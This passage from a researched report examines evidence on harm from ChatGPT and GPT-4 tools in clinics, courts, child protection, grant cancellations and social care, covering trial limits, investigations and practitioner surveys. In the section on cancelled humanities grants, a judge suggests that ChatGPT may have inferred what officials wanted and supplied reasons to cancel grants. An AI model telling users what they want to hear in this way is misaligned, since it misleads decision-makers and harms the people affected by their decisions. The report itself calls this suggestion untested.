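Field studies can miss serious harm if it is rare. In the Penda trial, reviewers linked none of the deaths or hospitalisations to AI Consult. When researchers observe no events among n people, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is about 3/n, or about one in 1,560 for the 4,693 patients in the AI group. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could seriously harm as many as 256 patients a year without contradicting the trial. The real number may well be zero, and the tool may also prevent harm, but the trial was too small to tell. The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognise harm caused by the tool, which is difficult when the harm comes from something the model left out.

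The researchers found no sign that the effect on treatment failure varied by age or sex. But only 64 patients in the AI group were over 55, and at a failure rate of 2%, only about one of them would have a treatment failure. If the tool doubled the risk for older patients, the trial would probably not detect it. The published patient characteristics also don't include income or ethnicity. A counterfactual audit could test much more cheaply whether the advice differs between groups, though it could not test the clinicians' decisions.

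Field trials also take so long that the model tested may be close to withdrawal when the results appear. The last patients joined the Penda trial in July 2025, and the results came out in June 2026, only months before GPT-4o's final withdrawal. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could substitute another model. A newer model may give better advice, but it may also respond differently to the same prompt and show red more or less often. Penda would have to check the thresholds again, and it could not use the panel's verdict on 1,000 alerts to judge how safe the new model's alerts are.

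## Investigations and court records of decisions that went wrong

The Penda trial was too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Investigators and judges, by contrast, start with a decision that has already gone wrong, and they can demand drafts, emails and sworn testimony. They seldom establish which model was involved. Most records name only ChatGPT, so readers have to infer the version from the date.

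### The doll in the court report

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes how a worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report on the risks to a young child. In 2023 the state's Children's Court was considering long-term arrangements for the child. The parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders.

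The report recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. It later counted the same doll among the parents' strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. Other wording, such as "alleged misconduct", also played down the danger.

The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report. About a week after it went to the court, a department lawyer read it on the day of a hearing and noticed the odd language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. The errors did not change any decision about the child. But the manager had missed a contradiction between two passages in the report, which should be easier to catch than a fact the model left out.

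The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Nobody could check this because the department's logs recorded only that staff had visited the website, not what they had typed. The investigators concluded that the worker had probably entered names, because names appeared throughout the suspect passages and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and then put them back. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names when demonstrating the tool.

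Everything the worker entered went to OpenAI, and the department lost control over how it was used. Leaving out the names might not have prevented this breach of confidentiality, because other details of a case can identify a family. A better model would not have prevented it either, because even a flawless report would have required the worker to disclose the same information. The mother, the father and the child's carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they found out.

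The worker had resigned, and the commissioner's office held the department accountable. At the time of the incident, the department had no specific rules on tools like ChatGPT and had briefed only managers and leaders on their risks. The office found serious breaches of two privacy principles, one on the accuracy of personal information and one on its security.

The department accepted both breaches but called the case an isolated incident. It also maintained that nobody could definitively confirm that the worker had entered personal information. Its own review casts some doubt on whether the case was isolated. Senior staff went through 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department emailed them to ask what they used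 such tools for, and ten replied.

None of these figures measures actual misuse. The signs of ChatGPT use included American spelling and unusually positive language, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor work. The reviewers found no other case in which the risk to a child was understated as badly.

The office ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using such tools and to block 15 of them, including ChatGPT, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026. The department had already issued guidance against entering client information, but the office considered this inadequate because the department couldn't tell whether staff followed it. A block still doesn't stop workers from using the tools on a personal phone.

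The worker drafted the report around September 2023, when free ChatGPT accounts ran on a model older than GPT-4. The investigators did not establish which version the worker used, so GPT-4 may not have produced the mistake about the doll.

### A Colombian judge's questions

In Colombia, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla made his use of ChatGPT public by including his questions and its answers in the reasoning of a ruling. A mother had asked for her autistic son to be exempt from charges for medical appointments, therapy and transport because the family could not afford them. Padilla asked ChatGPT legal questions about the health rights of children with autism. He decided the case on 30 January 2023, according to La Página. At the time, ChatGPT ran on a model older than GPT-4.

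Padilla defended ChatGPT as a drafting aid that judges could use without being replaced by it. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether this use had violated the right to due process. It found no violation, because Padilla had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying the decision, so the software had not replaced the judge. According to the headnotes, the court also ordered the health insurer not to charge for the boy's care and to authorise transport for him and a companion.

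The court set criteria for future use. Judges must be open about using such a tool, take responsibility for the result, verify its output and protect personal data. They must not let it replace human reasoning, and a person must stay in control. The court also ordered the country's judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to circulate the ruling to every court, which the council did in September 2024 through *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

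These criteria would rule out much careless use, but the finding about timing is hard to apply elsewhere. A judge who consults ChatGPT before deciding can write the same ruling as one who consults it afterwards, and usually only the judge knows which happened. Consulting it afterwards also carries a risk, because a judge who has already decided may phrase the question to suggest the expected answer.

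### Two withdrawn US rulings

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes. FedScoop reported that the errors included misquotations and references to parties unrelated to the cases. The public explanation came in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to both judges.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without telling anyone and against the policy of the judge's office. Neals did not specify the model in the letter. Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk had used Perplexity, a different AI product, to compile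 public information from the case file.

Both judges' main explanation was that an early draft had gone onto the court's record by mistake before the usual checks. Neals called this "human error" and Wingate "a lapse in human oversight". If they are right, the cases are poor evidence that reviewers overlook AI errors, because nobody carried out the checks. They do show how easily a draft that looks finished can be released without them. Neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft before it was released in his name.

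Both judges reported taking action over the junior person's conduct but did not say what the action was. Neals replaced a spoken ban on generative AI with a written one. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Printing is a simple and fairly good safeguard against invented citations, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist and the reviewer gets evidence independent of the model. It would do less to catch a false statement about the parties.

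Neither judge reported a breach of confidentiality. Wingate wrote that the clerk had entered no sealed or confidential information, and Neals wrote that the intern had no access to such information.

The judges also removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would cite them. This protects later litigants but makes the errors harder for outsiders to study, although Wingate's original order is still available as an attachment to a later motion. The mistakes were discovered quickly because each case had opposing lawyers with the skill and motive to check, and someone who applies for a benefit without a lawyer doesn't have that help.

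### Cancelled humanities grants

The most detailed record concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to examine how the government had chosen which grants to cancel.

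The new administration wanted to stop funding work connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The agency's staff rated each grant's connection to DEI as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office, then took over the process. Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted each grant's short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

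| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion |
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city codes | The industry influenced city officials |
| A documentary about the Colfax massacre of Black Americans | The event affected Black civil rights |
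| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | It recognises these veterans' contributions |

ChatGPT answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, and gave the focus on veterans as its reason. McMahon treats the contrast with the Chinese American project as race-based discrimination. Comparing the two projects resembles a counterfactual audit, but it is less controlled because they differed in more than the veterans' ethnicity.

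McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. This is possible but untested. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to culture, identity or inclusion. The length limit also left ChatGPT little room to express doubt or to distinguish a central theme from a passing mention.

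Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, noticed the problem when he reviewed the lists, although he had not been told that ChatGPT had written the reasons on them. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling grants whose stated reasons showed no connection with DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this advice, and DOGE sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. Experiments on over-reliance measure whether reviewers spot errors, but spotting them made no difference here because McDonald had no power to act on them.

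Recipients could not have learned any of this from the letter, one version of which said that their grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities". The 27 documents that the government first gave the court as its complete record did not reveal it either. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed that ChatGPT had been used.

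The government's lawyers argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out relevant context. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". The government also argued that a newly elected administration may set its own priorities, reward merit and cut waste. McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions.

McMahon accepted that an administration may change its priorities within the law, but rejected the government's other arguments. On responsibility, the judge wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". The officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared a grant. Fox also defended some of the answers under oath, agreeing, for instance, that the Colfax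 documentary counted as DEI because it focused on a single race.

ChatGPT's mistakes may have changed fewer outcomes than the examples suggest. The government had linked 1,057 of the about 1,477 entries on the lists of grants to cancel to DEI, which left about 420 without that label. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived. A "No" from ChatGPT therefore offered little protection. For many grants, ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway.

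On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The order required the government to withdraw the termination notices and inform every affected recipient, but not to pay out the money immediately. The cancellations would have been unlawful on the same grounds if Fox had sorted the grants without AI. The ruling names ChatGPT but doesn't specify the model. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model in March 2025, so it probably wrote the answers.

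### Books removed from school libraries in Iowa

In 2023, a school district in Mason City, Iowa, used ChatGPT to help it comply with a new state law requiring schools to remove library books that described or depicted a sex act. The district drew up a list of commonly challenged books and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained such a description. It removed 19 books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

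Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent responsible, defended the method by saying that staff could not read every book before the school year began and that the law gave them little guidance. Her complaint about the law is fair, but ChatGPT answered from what it had retained about each title from training, without access to the book itself. When the magazine *Popular Science* asked about the same 19 books in somewhat different words, ChatGPT classed only four as having explicit or sexual content.

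The case became public through press coverage. It is less well documented than the others because the evidence comes from journalists and the district's own statements rather than an official investigation. The version of ChatGPT used is unknown.

### What newer rules would have caught

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, directly address failures of this kind. They prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit, law, medicine, migration and essential government services. They also prohibit tailored legal or medical advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional.

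The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits, asylum and the courts. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also tell people when such a system helps to make a decision about them. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

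None of the cases fell under the Act, since all happened outside the EU and before its high-risk duties were due to begin. The table therefore shows what each rule would have done if it had applied.

| Case | OpenAI's rule on human review | The Act's duty of oversight | The Act's right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection report | Satisfied on paper, because a manager signed | A trained reviewer might have caught the doll error | Could have revealed ChatGPT's role to the parents |
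| Colombian ruling | Satisfied, because the judge decided | Little to add | Little to add, because the judge had disclosed the use |
| Withdrawn US rulings | Breached, if nobody reviewed the drafts | Would require a competent reviewer, but a draft could still slip past | Could have revealed the use of AI before October |
| Humanities grants | Satisfied on paper, because officials decided | Would require a reviewer with the authority McDonald lacked | Could have revealed ChatGPT's role without a lawsuit |
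| School library books | Possibly breached, if nobody checked the answers | Would require someone able to judge the books | Unlikely to help, because no individual was the subject of the decision |

OpenAI's rule requires human review but doesn't specify how thorough it has to be. The rule would have prevented the fewest of these bad decisions, because a person approved the result in most of the cases. OpenAI also can't easily tell from a typed question whether anyone will check the answer.

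The Act requires more, especially about authority, but it may not cover such cases. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, and ChatGPT is a general product. An organisation that uses it for a high-risk purpose can take on the duties of a maker, but it is less clear how this applies when an intern uses ChatGPT. The listed uses in education cover matters such as admissions and exams, not library books, and research grants don't fit well into the category of essential public benefits.

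An organisation could satisfy much of the right to an explanation by disclosing that it used ChatGPT, what it asked and how much weight it gave the answer. The right doesn't require anyone to reconstruct what happened inside the model. Such a disclosure would have been far more useful to the grant recipients than the letter they received. But they would first have had to suspect that a model was involved, unless the government had met its separate duty to inform them.

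The timetable is a further weakness. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26. For those uses, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is outside that chapter, but it covers only systems that the chapter classifies as high-risk, so a delay could weaken it too.

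Older safeguards exposed or corrected most of these failures. Victoria's commissioner relied on privacy law, McMahon relied on the US Constitution, and the two federal judges relied on corrections from the lawyers in their cases. These safeguards work only when someone with standing to complain discovers the problem.

### What case reports leave out

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. If investigators find ten faulty reports, those could be half of 20 or 1% of 1,000, and the published record would look the same either way.

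The known cases are also an unusual selection. A lawyer noticed strange prose, opposing counsel checked quotations, a judge chose to print the chat, and plaintiffs forced the government to hand over its spreadsheets. A decision-maker who reads ChatGPT's answer and rewrites it in their own words leaves no such trace. Even with logs, staff interviews and 796 files, the Victorian department couldn't establish how many documents ChatGPT had helped to write.

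Investigators can also blame the model for a person's mistake. In Victoria, poor work by staff sometimes closely resembled ChatGPT's text, and nobody compared error rates in reports written with and without ChatGPT.

Discovery may become less likely as models improve, since odd phrasing and invented quotations gave several of these documents away.

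## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Very few staff replied when Victoria's child protection department asked how they used tools like ChatGPT. People tend to be more open with outside researchers who promise anonymity. Practitioners can tell these researchers about uses that leave no record and problems that never reach an investigator, but they can't report errors they didn't notice.

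### British GPs want training

*Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 1,000 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK, conducted early in 2024. The team repeated the survey with 1,005 GPs in January 2025. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) covers the results on use, and *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* (Kharko, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) covers those on opinions.

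The survey asked GPs whether they had ever purposely used generative AI to assist in any aspect of clinical practice. A quarter said yes in 2025, up from a fifth. Of these 249 users, 71% had used ChatGPT. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model by then, but the question covered any past use, so some GPs may have used earlier versions. The most common use was writing up appointments (35% of users), and 27% had asked for possible diagnoses (67 GPs, or about 7% of everyone surveyed).

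| Statement | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPs will need more support or training | 80% | 79% |
| AI will improve documentation | 59% | 69% |
| AI will make healthcare more efficient | 47% | 59% |
| More patients will rely on AI instead of seeking medical care | 62% | 59% |
| AI will improve diagnostic accuracy | 40% | 44% |

Respondents ask most clearly for training, and 95% had received none from their employer. Training might well help with privacy, for example by teaching GPs what not to type into a chat window. It is less certain to prevent over-reliance, since the physicians in the Pakistani experiment had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the advice was flawed.

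GPs were less sure about harm to patients. In the 2024 survey, 55% felt AI could increase inequities and 54% saw potential for patient harm, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*. In 2025, 32% answered "don't know" on inequities and the rest were evenly split, so only about a third of the sample expected an increase. The fall may not reflect a change of mind, because the team had reworded some answer options. Kharko and colleagues also report that older GPs worried more about inequities, but their percentages show the opposite, with 44% of those aged 56 or over agreeing, compared with 61% of those aged 35 or under.

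Sixty per cent of the GPs disagreed that AI would increase patient privacy. Kharko and colleagues interpret this as a belief that AI puts privacy at risk, but GPs who expected no change would also have disagreed.

Nobody can calculate a response rate for the 2025 survey. It ran on a website for doctors where about 25,500 GPs were active, and it closed once it had enough answers. Of the 1,141 people who opened it, 88% finished, but GPs interested in AI may have been more likely to open it.

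Only 3% of GPs said their employer had banned these tools, and those GPs were more likely than others to use them. Blease and colleagues find this worrying. But an employer may issue a ban after noticing that staff use ChatGPT, and a GP who never uses it may not know the rules, so the finding doesn't show that bans encourage use. The group included only 35 GPs, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

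### Why clinicians in Kenya didn't ask for advice

The fullest interviews about a GPT-4 tool come from Penda Health, whose Kenyan clinics use AI Consult. For *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff from eight of the 16 clinics, chosen to include both heavy and light users of the tool. The 42 participants included 26 clinical officers and ten clinic managers. They described the first version, which gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, so their reasons explain why they didn't consult the tool or follow its answers, but not why clinicians ignored the automatic alerts in the later version.

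The main reason clinicians gave for not using the tool was confidence. They might not open it if a case looked familiar, and six interviewees used it only for complex or ambiguous cases. Others mentioned slow internet connections and the extra typing. Some said the tool recommended drugs they couldn't get in Kenya, tests their clinics didn't usually do, or treatment that differed from the national protocol, for instance on fluids for dehydration. Four said it misidentified medicines, including one who said it identified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

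Obong'o and colleagues conclude that because clinicians are overconfident, they will underuse a tool that responds only when asked. This is plausible, since a doctor who has misjudged a case as simple sees no reason to ask for help. But the study didn't check whether clinicians made more errors than they realised in the cases they handled alone, so some of them may have been right not to ask.

The complaints about local practice and the physicians' review of 1,469 records from the same period can both be right. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* reports that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. But clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over the three months of the review, according to Agweyu and colleagues, so a 1% failure rate would produce roughly 350 bad answers. That is three or four for each of about a hundred clinicians,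 enough to remember and complain about. Advice can also follow the guidelines and still recommend a drug that the clinic doesn't stock.

### Approval without obedience

Penda's clinicians gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the answers they rated from the first version of the tool, although they rated only 31% of its answers. Yet they had left their notes unchanged in most of the visits that physicians reviewed. The interviews suggest one explanation. Ten participants used the tool occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made, and a clinician who gets that confirmation will like the answer but have no reason to change the notes.

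The second version, with its automatic alerts, was just as popular. At the end of the 2025 rollout, 36 of the 57 clinicians who had it answered an anonymous survey. All 36 said it improved the quality of their care, and three quarters said it did so substantially. Even if all the others disagreed, most of the 57 would still have approved. In the later trial, however, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of red alerts, though reviewers considered most of the alerts sound.

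Clinicians can ignore most alerts and still be right that the tool helps. If a clinician sees 400 patients in a few months, gets a red alert for 40% of them, and fully follows a fifth of those alerts, the tool has still changed the care of 32 patients. A single dramatic case may influence the clinician's opinion more than all of these. Njeri, a clinical officer, said she would have missed an infant's possible heart defect without the tool, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis, according to an article on the website of the New York radio station WNYC.

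Clinicians' approval of a tool is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately, because it captures little of the good advice they dismissed and none of the errors that both they and the model missed.

### Social workers who check their own records

In the UK, social workers increasingly use tools that record a conversation and draft the case notes from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, studied these tools in 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The institute's researcher Oliver Bruff described the 39 interviews, most of them with social workers, in a webinar published as CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

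Bruff named Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot as prominent products. He compared the models behind such tools to those that power ChatGPT but didn't say which models the tools use, so the errors below can't be attributed to GPT-4 specifically.

The worst error was a draft that said someone had symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed it. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names, or recorded the weather and the family's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments distressed a child. One social worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

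Workers varied widely in how much of the text they checked. Some read every line against their memory of the conversation and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes before pasting the text into the council's system. The time saved therefore depends partly on how little a worker checks, which is a problem for councils that buy these tools to save time. Bruff said that councils' evaluations tended to measure efficiency rather than the quality of the records.

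None of the interviewees admitted to leaving AI errors in their own records, but some worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records. The people who agreed to be interviewed may have been unusually careful. It is at least as likely that they missed some errors in their own records, just as most of the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed some errors in the drafts.

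The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a finding that social workers accept full responsibility for what the tools write. Bruff asked whether some of it should fall on councils or on the companies that make the models. This is again the problem of blame without control, which a council can ease or worsen by how it uses the time the tools save. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that staff in a pilot of Magic Notes saved up to nine hours a week. He refused to fill that time with more cases, but said some other areas had seen it as an opportunity to do so. Social workers in those areas would have less time to check each record.

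Social workers also worried about consent. Some children were uncomfortable with a recording device because it reminded them of police interviews. In adult care, social workers said they wouldn't use the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia. Some councils banned the tools from statutory work (duties that the law imposes), and some police forces banned them from joint meetings with social workers and children. Individual social workers had to reconcile these rules themselves.

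### Managers who consulted ChatGPT

Research on managers relies more on experiments than on interviews. In *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making*, Humberd and Galli Geleilate (2024) asked MBA students to imagine managing delivery drivers for Amazon. The drivers were switching off an app that tracked speeding, hard braking and phone use. They found the app invasive and sometimes unfair, and were struggling to meet deadlines. One group had to consult ChatGPT before proposing three solutions, while the others had to rely on their own reflections and experience.

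The students who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely as the others to propose tighter control, such as punishing drivers, installing cameras or encouraging drivers to report one another. Those who hadn't consulted it more often wanted to listen to the drivers, negotiate with them or reconsider their workload. ChatGPT's advice doesn't fully explain the difference, because its users favoured control even when it had also suggested more humane options. In their MIT Sloan Management Review article, Humberd and Galli Geleilate suggest that using the technology put people in a more detached frame of mind.

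The instructions may also have mattered, since students told to draw on their own experience may have remembered having a bad boss. A third group that consulted a management textbook would have helped separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of not being asked to reflect. If the explanation is right, though, auditing the model's advice or measuring adherence to it would not detect the harm to the drivers, because the managers weren't following the advice.

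Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Because everyone forecast the same share, the accuracy result depends heavily on how its price moved, and the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate if the price had risen sharply.

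Hao, Demir and Eyers (2024), in *Exploring collaborative decision-making*, studied real decisions, but with only 14 staff at three companies. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the participants discussed questions such as how to launch a food delivery service in Ireland. They spent half an hour on their own ideas, half an hour with ChatGPT 4.0 and half an hour combining the two, and rated the process on scales from 1 to 5.

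Hao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT eased the mental load and reduced people's reliance on mental shortcuts, but warn that people may rely on it too much. The evidence for either is weak. No group spent the extra time without ChatGPT, so further discussion alone might have helped. The ratings are also only impressions. In the food delivery case, the score for ChatGPT's transparency rose from 3.38 to 4.13 after staff asked it for more, and the score for bias from 3.19 to 3.69. Four people found the longer answers clearer, but they may not have learned how ChatGPT produced them.

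### Whether skills fade

OpenAI warned in 2023 that users might lose the skill to check the model's work. Many workers think this is happening to them. In a survey by the IT company GoTo, half of employees said they were too dependent on AI at work, and 46% of Generation Z workers said relying on it made them less intelligent (HR Dive, 2026). The survey measured workers' beliefs about themselves and did not test their skills.

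Dirk Lindebaum, a management scholar at the University of Bath, worries that some managers will never develop judgement because generative AI replaces lessons they would otherwise learn first-hand. In the university's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, he suggests that having to justify decisions can counteract this, since managers then have to work out for themselves whatever the AI can't explain satisfactorily.

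The best-known survey on the question is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025). They asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI and found that those with more confidence in it reported less critical thinking. It is tempting to conclude that trust makes people think less, but at least two other explanations fit:

- People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thinking anyway.
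- People who don't check the answers find fewer errors, and so become more confident. In that case, the lack of thinking causes the trust.

Participants reported both their own confidence and their own thinking, and someone who finds a task effortless may not notice how much thinking it took. To establish the cause, researchers would have to randomly vary people's confidence and then measure how well they caught errors.

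Penda's clinicians describe gaining skill rather than losing it. Eight of those whom Obong'o and colleagues interviewed said that they learned from the tool, and respondents to the 2025 survey said much the same. The software's records give this some support. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the first check of the treatment was red fell by 10 to 15 percentage points among clinicians with the tool and stayed flat among the others, so a general improvement at the clinics can't explain the difference.

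But even if the clinicians' decisions improved and not just their notes, they still had the tool at the time, and they might do worse without it. Obong'o and colleagues note that they didn't study dependence, and that there is little research on what happens when such a tool is withdrawn. Penda could test this fairly easily, because its software can check notes without showing the clinician the result. It could hide the alerts for a month from clinicians who had used them for a year and see whether their errors increased. But their patients would lose a possible safeguard for that month, so Penda would have to ask them first.

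### What affected people are asked

Researchers ask practitioners about these tools far more often than they ask the people whose cases are being decided. Obong'o and colleagues used routine satisfaction scores instead of interviewing patients. The scores rose from about 74 to 77 as use of the tool spread, but the rise could have had many causes.

Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England for *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. Each carer read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool summarised the conversation, and a check of the summary by the social worker was mentioned in only one of them.

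Carers judged the third version much less fair on almost every measure. When the social worker checked the summary, they rated the process about as highly as one using handwritten notes. The checked process scored higher on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on being treated as a person rather than a case. In their comments, most carers accepted the tools on conditions such as a human check and a clear chance to consent. A minority, many of them older, rejected AI in social care altogether.

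These answers concern an imagined assessment. Meers and colleagues told carers that a social worker had checked the summary, without saying how. The interviews with social workers suggest that checking could mean anything from skimming the summary for two minutes to correcting it line by line. When the innovation charity Nesta asked members of the public about Magic Notes, 89% agreed that human oversight was a necessary safeguard, but some also worried that social workers would become complacent and check less over time.
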